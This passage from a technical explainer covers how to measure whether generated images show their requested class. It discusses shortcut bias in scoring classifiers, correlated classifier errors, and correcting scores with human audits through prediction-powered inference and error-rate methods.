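The generator and discriminator have opposing training goals for realism, but both are trained so that the built-in classifier assigns each generated image its intended class. If the generator adds a faint pattern to every "frog" image, the classifier can learn to associate that pattern with "frog", which lowers the classification loss for both networks. The classifier must also label real frogs correctly, and the realism test discourages obvious patterns, but neither requirement forces the generator to produce a recognizable frog.

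Scoring such a generator with its own built-in classifier would be close to circular. Odena and colleagues used a separate Inception network, and its low accuracy on the generated images shows that training with a built-in classifier did not guarantee a high score. Part of the shortfall may come from the number of classes, since each built-in classifier had to distinguish only ten while Inception had to choose among 1,000.

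A built-in classifier can also change which images the generator produces. Wang and colleagues, who used this kind of GAN to reconstruct images from brain signals, report that it tended to produce images that were easy to classify rather than hard ones.

### Classifier guidance

Diffusion models can use a classifier while drawing. At each step, a diffusion model estimates how to change a noisy image $x_t$ to make it more plausible. Bayes' rule shows how to adjust that change for a requested class $y$:

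$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t|y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t).$$

The symbol $\nabla_{x_t}$ means the direction in which small changes to the pixels increase a quantity fastest. The first term on the right comes from a diffusion model that ignores class, and the second from a classifier trained on noisy images. In classifier guidance, a strength setting $s$ multiplies the second term:

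$$g(x_t,y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y|x_t),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the classifier's estimate.

A simple adversarial attack uses the same kind of step. It changes an image $x$ to

$$x' = x + \eta\,\nabla_x\log p_\phi(y|x),$$

with a small step size $\eta$, to make the classifier more confident in label $y$. The gradient shows which pixel changes will raise the classifier's confidence, and it makes no distinction between adding a frog's eyes and adding a pattern that no person would notice.

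Guidance is less likely than an attack to produce an invisible signal, because the diffusion model keeps pulling the image toward plausible pictures. This protection weakens as guidance gets stronger. The evaluator should never score the images with the guiding classifier, and should be careful with other classifiers trained on the same data, because different networks often learn the same hidden patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues' work on adversarial examples suggests.

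Most current diffusion models instead use classifier-free guidance, the method described earlier. This removes the separate classifier and its individual quirks, but not shortcuts in the training data, as the X-ray calculation shows.

### Filtering images with a classifier

Developers may also generate many images and keep only those that a classifier labels as requested, or labels with a confidence above some cutoff such as 80%. Suppose 700 of 1,000 generated images show the right class. The filter keeps 90% of the right images and 30% of the wrong ones:

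| | Generated | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right class | 700 | 630 |
| Wrong class | 300 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 |
| Share showing the right class | 70% | 87.5% |

Filtering improved the set, but the classifier's score overstates the improvement. Before filtering, the classifier gave the requested label to 720 of 1,000 images, a score of 72%. Only those 720 remain after filtering, so the score is now 100%, even though 90 of them are wrong.

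An independent classifier with the same error rates would score the kept images at

$$0.875 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.3 = 82.5\%.$$

This is five points below the true share, because the second classifier rejects some good images and accepts some bad ones.

Independence is a demanding condition. It means that once we know whether an image is correct, knowing the filter's output doesn't help predict the second classifier's output. Suppose instead that the second classifier repeats the filter's output on a random half of the images, perhaps because both use the same backgrounds, and classifies the rest independently. Its score would be 91.25%, halfway between 82.5% and 100%, and would now overstate the share of correct images.

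If the generator can't take a class label, a developer may use a classifier to label the images afterwards. The "requested" label is then the classifier's prediction, so scoring the images with the same classifier only confirms that it repeats that prediction.

Filters can also help counter bias. *DDB* (2025) generates images to break shortcuts in a training set, then removes unsuitable ones using a classifier's predictions and attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced the prediction. This kind of filter can reject an image that the classifier labeled correctly because of its background.

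### Why agreement between classifiers is weak evidence

It may seem safer to run ten classifiers and report the average. That helps with their individual mistakes but not with the ones they share. If $q$ is the true share of images that show the requested class, the score from classifier $k$ is

$$S_k = q + b + e_k,$$

where $b$ is the error common to all the classifiers and $e_k$ is the remaining error of each one. Averaging over more classifiers shrinks the $e_k$ part toward zero and leaves $b$ as it was. In the X-ray example, ten classifiers that all use the mark would agree perfectly that every generated image is correct, although the anatomy is right only half the time.

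The margins of error described earlier have the same problem, because repeating the training can't reveal a bias that every run learns from the same photographs.

Khan and colleagues scored *GenSyn10* with 17 classifiers, all of which had learned the ten classes from CIFAR-10 photographs. Their results are good evidence about how much the choice of network matters. But if CIFAR-10 has a shortcut that the generators also reproduce, all 17 scores could be too high.

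### Changing the classifier

The most informative second classifier is one that lacks whatever the first one has in common with the generator.

| Shared by generator and classifier | Possible shared bias | A better second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | The scanner mark | Trained on X-rays from other hospitals |
| Pretrained network | CLIP's mistaken idea of a "nail" | Built without CLIP |
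| Guiding or filtering classifier | That classifier's own errors | Trained separately, on other data if possible |

Recent research on generators trained with pretrained networks follows a similar rule. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses three networks in training and reports a separate score computed with three others. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) uses CLIP and DINOv2 to test some generators trained with help from a network called DINOv3, but it counts only CLIP as strictly independent because DINOv2 belongs to the same family as DINOv3.

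CLIP was a suitable choice for those generators, but it would be a poor one for Stable Diffusion, which itself uses CLIP. Since no network is independent of every generator, the choice of classifier depends on which generator is being tested.

Each classifier needs its own baseline, measured on the same real images. Suppose the original classifier scores 90% on real X-rays from the original hospital and 100% on generated ones, while a classifier trained at another hospital scores 80% and 50%. The second classifier's low score on generated images alone could reflect its lower accuracy on real ones. But its accuracy falls 30 points from real to generated images while the first classifier's rises 10, which suggests that the first uses something the second doesn't.

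A difference like this does not identify the shortcut, because it could also come from a change of style that one classifier handles better, as described earlier. Agreement does not rule out a shortcut either, because separate datasets can contain the same one. Anglers often photograph fish in their hands, so classifiers trained on two unrelated collections of tench pictures could both rely on fingers to recognize the fish.

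### Balancing, removing or covering the shortcut

If the evaluator suspects a particular shortcut, the first step is to count how often it appears. Roos and colleagues do this by generating $N$ images for class $y$ and calculating

$$\hat{\rho}_y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is 1 if image $x_i$ has the feature that usually goes with the class and 0 if it doesn't. For the X-rays, the mark would appear on 100% of generated "sick" images, compared with 90% of real ones. The count is only as reliable as the method of detecting the feature. Roos and colleagues could measure background colors directly, but they relied on a vision-language model to identify gender.

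Next, the evaluator can test the classifier on real images in which the shortcut is equally common in every class, like the BFFHQ test set. If half the sick and half the healthy X-rays have the mark, a classifier that uses only the mark scores 50%. This test shows whether the classifier relies on the mark, but not how good the generated images are.

To do that, the evaluator has to break the link between the mark and the disease in the generated images too. If some sick images lack the mark, scoring marked and unmarked images separately is enough. In the X-ray example, every sick image has the mark, so the evaluator would have to erase it from all of them. The first classifier would then label every image "healthy" and score 50%.

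Covering a small mark is easy, but other features need more elaborate editing. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) describes RoentMod, a tool that adds a chosen disease to a chest X-ray while preserving unrelated anatomy. Researchers have used it to find classifiers that respond to the wrong findings. But edits made by a generative model can introduce the problem they are meant to detect. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) found that diffusion-based editing of medical images also makes unintended changes, which follow associations in the clinical data.

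When the evaluator doesn't know which shortcut to look for, a broader test is to cover the object and score what remains. Here are invented results for frogs, in a test with ten classes:

| Images labelled "frog" | Whole image | Frog covered | Background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 85% | 20% | 80% |
| Generated | 85% | 60% | 45% |

The scores on whole images are identical. But the classifier recognizes most of the generated images with the frog removed, probably because the generator nearly always adds a pond. It recognizes fewer than half of them from the frog alone.

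Covering a frog with a frog-shaped mask leaves its outline visible, so a rectangle is safer. Most classifiers aren't trained on images with large blank areas, which can lower accuracy regardless of class, so the evaluator should mask real images the same way. Masking can't separate the object from a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as scanner noise, or one within the object, such as an unnatural skin texture.

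Removing one shortcut may leave others in place, as Fay and colleagues' point about medical data implies. An evaluator can test what a check detects by planting a shortcut on purpose. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* adds noise or small squares to skin and chest images and varies how strongly they correlate with the class. An evaluator could train both a generator and a classifier on such images, then see whether the check reveals the shortcut.

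### When rankings survive a biased classifier

A biased classifier can still rank generators correctly, even though their individual scores are wrong, if it adds about the same error to every generator's score.

Shmelkov and colleagues tested whether their rankings of GANs depended on the kind of classifier. They used a neural network and then random forests, which combine many decision trees, to score four GANs trained on CIFAR-100.

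| Generator | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 59.4% | 19.5% |
| WGAN-GP, larger version | 40.4% | 16.6% |
| WGAN-GP, smaller version | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| DCGAN | 2.4% | 3.0% |

The order is the same with the random forest, although it recognized far fewer of the better images. The order of the synthetic-to-real scores also stayed the same. Built-in classifiers don't seem to have determined the ranking either, because the DCGAN and both versions of WGAN-GP had one, while SNGAN, which came first, used another method of conditioning on the class.

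This is encouraging but limited evidence. Two unrelated rankings of four generators would match once in 24 times, and the gap between the top two shrank from 19 points to 3. Both classifiers had also learned from the same CIFAR-100 photographs, so they could have learned the same shortcut.

The classifier can rank generators in the wrong order when one reproduces the bias more strongly than another. Suppose a second X-ray generator draws the correct anatomy every time and puts the mark on 90% of sick images and 10% of healthy ones, just as in the real data. The classifier that uses the mark scores this generator at 90% and the generator that draws anatomy at random at 100%, so it ranks the worse generator higher.

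Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about FID. They consider it reliable for tracking a training run and generally sound for comparing small changes to one model, but less reliable for comparing generators with different designs or training methods, especially if only one used ImageNet pretraining. The same caution makes sense for the real-to-synthetic score. Roos and colleagues found that the guidance scale and the number of steps can both affect the shortcuts, so an evaluator who changes either setting should check whether the shortcuts have changed, even when working with a single model.

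## Checking the score against human labels

Comparing classifiers may not reveal a shortcut that they all share with the generator. A more direct check is to have people label a random sample of the generated images. The evaluator can then use these labels to correct the classifier's score on the full set.

The labellers shouldn't see the requested label, because someone who knows that a blurry animal is meant to be a frog is more likely to see one. With few classes, they can choose from a list that includes "none of these" and "unclear". These options let them reject the bull drawn for "bullfrog", which a CIFAR-10 classifier can't do. With 1,000 classes, the evaluator can ask "Does this show a tench?" and add an equal number of questions that name the wrong class, so that always answering "yes" doesn't produce a high score.

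The labellers shouldn't see the classifier's predictions. In *EquiSteer* (2026), which measures how often people in generated images have certain attributes, two annotators labelled 600 images without seeing the classifier's predictions.

### Correcting the score

Suppose a classifier "accepts" an image when it gives it the requested label, and people accept an image when their label matches the request. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the classifier accepts image $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y_i$ be the same for people. With $N$ generated images, $n$ of them audited, the estimated share that show the requested class is

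$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j).$$

The first term is the ordinary score. The second is the average difference between the human and machine verdicts in the audit.

In an invented example, the classifier accepts 88% of 5,000 images, and people label 200 of them:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts | 156 | 20 | 176 |
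| Classifier rejects | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The classifier accepts 20 images that people reject and rejects 4 that people accept. The correction is (4 − 20)/200, or −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 80%.

The classifier helps correct for an audit sample that happens to be easier than the full set of images. In this audit, people accepted 80% of the images, which matches the corrected estimate. If the sample had by chance contained more easy images, the classifier might have accepted 91% of it and people 83%. The corrected estimate would still be 80%, while human labels alone would give 83%.

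This adjustment also narrows the 95% interval, which is approximately

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{s^2_f}{N}},$$

where $s^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the differences between the verdicts and $s^2_f$ is the variance of the classifier's verdicts. Here they are 0.114 and 0.106, which gives a margin of 4.8 points and an interval from 75.2% to 84.8%. Human labels alone would give 74.5% to 85.5%. The gain is modest, but matching it without the classifier would take about 270 human labels instead of 200.

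The general method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for averages, medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They note that the version for averages is the "difference estimator" from survey research.

The method doesn't require an accurate classifier, because poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not invalid (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). However, the evaluator must not use the audited images to train the classifier or adjust its cutoff. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a version for cases where the same labels have to be used for both training and auditing.

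### How much the classifier helps

In *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for how text-to-image models handle negation, people accepted 34.3% of 600 generated images and the automatic evaluator accepted 36.8%. The evaluator disagreed with people on 77 images (12.8%), wrongly passing 46 and wrongly failing 31. Most of these errors canceled out, so the overall rates differed by only 2.5 points.

An evaluator whose labels match human labels less often can make the estimate less precise. On the same images, the evaluator mPLUG accepted only 8.8% and rejected 170 that people accepted. Correcting its score with the formula above would give a slightly wider interval than using the human labels alone.

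*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight $\lambda$ to give the machine verdicts:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n).$$

Here $\bar{Y}_n$ is the share of audited images that people accept, and $\bar{f}_N$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the classifier's acceptance rates on all the images and on the audited ones. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value in the 200-image example is about 0.7, which reduces the margin from 4.8 to 4.5 points. According to *PPI++*, choosing $\lambda$ this way is essentially never worse than either simpler method.

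### Correcting with error rates

An older correction uses two error rates instead of an average difference. The classifier's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of correct images that it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of incorrect images that it rejects. If the true share of correct images is $\theta$, the classifier's score should be

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper and set out for AI judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

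$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the audit above, the sensitivity is 156/160, or 97.5%, and the specificity is 20/40, or 50%. The formula gives (0.88 + 0.50 − 1)/0.475, which is again 80%.

Measuring these rates on real images, which already have labels, would avoid the audit but could make the score less accurate. Suppose the classifier recognizes 97.5% of real frogs and calls only 1% of other real animals frogs (a specificity of 99%). The formula then turns the score of 88% into 90%, which is further from the true 80%.

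A real photograph that doesn't show a frog usually shows something else clearly, such as a truck or a horse, but a failed generated picture of a frog may be a green lump beside a pond, which the classifier is much more likely to accept as a frog. Labelling more real photographs would therefore measure the 99% more precisely without making it apply to the generated images. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about language-model evaluations, where a larger calibration sample gives a narrower interval that still depends on the error rates carrying over.

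Even with the right error rates, this method can be imprecise. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the method's standard error grows as the denominator, Youden's $J$, shrinks. $J$ is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. Here it is 0.475, and the margin of error is about 7.9 points, compared with 5.5 for the human labels alone.

Error-rate correction has one advantage. It still works if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a second generator draws the right class only 60% of the time, and the classifier's error rates are the same as in the first audit. The classifier would accept 78.5% of its images. The error-rate formula correctly gives 60%, but subtracting the 8 points found for the first generator gives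 70.5%.

But the classifier's error rates can change from one generator to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the equivalent problem with language models that graded other models' answers. On biology questions, one judge's $J$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. Auditing each generator separately is safer.

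### Accurate classifiers that measure generators badly

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, checked how well classifiers estimate the share of women among generated faces. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs. For one of them, StyleGAN2, people labelled 64.2% of the faces as women. Four classifiers gave lower figures:

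| Classifier | Accuracy on real women | Accuracy on real men | Share of women measured | After error-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

ResNet-18 was about 97% accurate on average, but its estimate of the share of women was still off by 3.2 points, a relative error of 5%. The errors didn't cancel out because it mistook women for men more often than the reverse, and there were more women to misclassify. Teo and colleagues note that the relative improvement reported for an earlier method of making generators fairer was 2.35%, smaller than the relative error of any of these four classifiers.

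A rare group can be hard to measure even with a better classifier. When Stable Diffusion was given the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", people labelled 18.6% of the results as women, while CLIP estimated 20.3%. CLIP misclassified only 2.5% of photos of real men, but the generated images showed four times as many men as women, so even this small error rate raised the estimate noticeably.

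The correction in the last column of the table uses error rates from real faces. It worked because those rates were nearly the same on generated faces. ResNet-18, for example, was 94.0% accurate on StyleGAN2's women and 98.4% on its men. But Teo and colleagues could confirm this only because they had labelled the generated faces by hand. Their task was also more favorable than the usual test of class information, because it divided recognizable faces into two groups and included no images that showed neither.

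### When people are a poor reference

Shmelkov and colleagues ran a human study of the GANs they had scored on CIFAR-100. Five people looked at pairs of images generated for the same class and chose the more realistic one. Each person made 100 comparisons between SNGAN and each of three other generators, for 1,500 in total.

| Compared with SNGAN (classifier score 59.4%) | Classifier score | Times people chose SNGAN |
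|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 2.4% | 368 of 500 |
| WGAN-GP, smaller version | 4.3% | 274 of 500 |
| WGAN-GP, larger version | 40.4% | 230 of 500 |

Only the preference over DCGAN was statistically significant. Shmelkov and colleagues conclude that human studies can miss differences that matter for classification. The classifier recognized few of the smaller WGAN-GP's images, yet people found them about as realistic as SNGAN's. However, the participants were judging realism, and a picture can look like a real photograph without showing the requested class. They might have separated the two generators easily if they had been asked to name the object.

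Human judgments of satellite-style images also depend on the question asked. In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) analyzed answers from 88 people about real and generated images. People preferred one Stable Diffusion model most often when they compared outputs for the same land-cover map, but gave its images the lowest realism ratings when they saw them individually.

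In another part of the study, participants decided whether an original image and an altered one showed the same scene. The researchers also measured how similar changes affected the Fréchet Inception distance (FID):

| Change | FID (lower is better) | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09 | 97.13% |
| Rotation, with slight shifting and resizing | 36.51 | 94.05% |
| Flip | 2.33 | 91.80% |
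| Noise | 54.98 | 79.20% |

Rotation made FID 17 times as high but barely affected recognition. Çağlar and Temizel suspect that networks trained on ImageNet are sensitive to orientation, which means little in a picture taken from above. They didn't test a scoring classifier, but one trained on ordinary photographs could have the same weakness. Human labels would help reveal it.

People were much less reliable at judging whether an image matched a land-cover map. They were right 72.9% of the time for real images and 72.4% for generated ones, where guessing would give about 50%. An audit based on such judgments would contain many human errors. The evaluator can detect this by including real images with known labels in the audit. If people judge only 73% of the real images correctly, a result of 72% on generated ones doesn't mean that 28% of them fail to match their labels.

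Labeling medical images usually takes specialists, who can disagree. Doctors can often settle a disagreement about a real skin lesion by examining the tissue, but a generated lesion has no tissue to examine. It takes at least two specialists to measure how much opinions differ. In *A Foundational EDM2-Based Generative Model for High-Resolution Synthetic Fetal Ultrasound Imaging* (Mannering, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one experienced clinician rated 100 images. The real ones averaged 3.12 out of 5 and the synthetic ones 2.07. The survey covered quality and whether each image was real, but not which of the six anatomical classes it showed, so it doesn't provide a human check on class information.

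### How many images to audit

The audit size depends on the margin of error the evaluator needs. If the rates of disagreement are the same as in the 200-image example, and the classifier scores 5,000 images, the approximate numbers are:

| Margin of error | Audited images, with the classifier's score | Audited images, human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 180 | 250 |
| ±3 points | 530 | 680 |
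| ±2 points | 1,370 | 1,540 |

The evaluator can use a pilot audit of 100 or 200 images to roughly estimate the disagreement rate and plan the rest of the audit. Generating and scoring more images also helps, but only until the audit becomes the main source of uncertainty.

An audit large enough for the whole set may be too small to give reliable results for each class. If 200 images cover ten classes equally, human labels alone give a margin of error of about 17 points for a class with 80% correct images. Sampling the same number of images from each class ensures that no class is left out by chance, but reliable results for a particular class may require another 100 or 200 images of it.

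It can also help to audit more of the images on which the classifier is unsure. Suppose it is highly confident about 3,500 of the 5,000 images and less confident about the other 1,500. The evaluator audits 100 from each group, and people accept 95 of the first and 45 of the second. The simple average is 70%, which is too low because the audit includes too many difficult images. Weighting each group by its share of the full set gives the right estimate:

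$$0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 45\% = 80\%.$$

The margin is about 4.2 points, smaller than either method gave on the random sample of 200. The evaluator still shouldn't skip the confident group, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

At least two people should label each audited image independently. Their raw agreement can look high by chance when most images are correct, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

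$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The formula also works for a classifier and a person. In the 200-image audit, they agree on 88% of images, but chance alone would produce 72.8%, so kappa is only 0.56.

*DefaultShift* (2026), a study of faster versions of text-to-image models, reports a larger audit in which fifteen people labelled 300 images. Each image received three judgments, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.71 for an object's color and 0.64 for its background.

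The labellers could also answer "unclear". The automatic evaluator's accuracy on color was 91.2% for the clear cases but 79.3% when the study counted the rest as errors. Anyone who evaluates images this way should therefore report how many were unclear and recalculate the result with those counted as failures.

The study also checked whether the automatic evaluator was equally accurate on each version of the model. Its color accuracy was 93.3% on images from the original model and 89.5% on images from a faster version. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from −4.6 to 12.0 points, so the audit was too small to rule out a substantial drop.

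High agreement between a machine and people can also be misleading if the developers adjusted the machine on similar images. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), a study of text-to-image errors, used one set of human-labelled images to improve its AI annotator's questions and tested the annotator on another. But 87% of the test images shared a prompt with an image in the first set, so agreement may be lower on new prompts. Keeping all images from the same prompt in the same set would avoid this overlap.

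If the labellers disagree often, the evaluator should calculate a separate corrected score from each person's answers. One person might accept 76% of the images and another 84%, perhaps because they have different standards for a half-formed frog. A larger audit would measure both figures more precisely, but the evaluator would still have to decide which standard to use.
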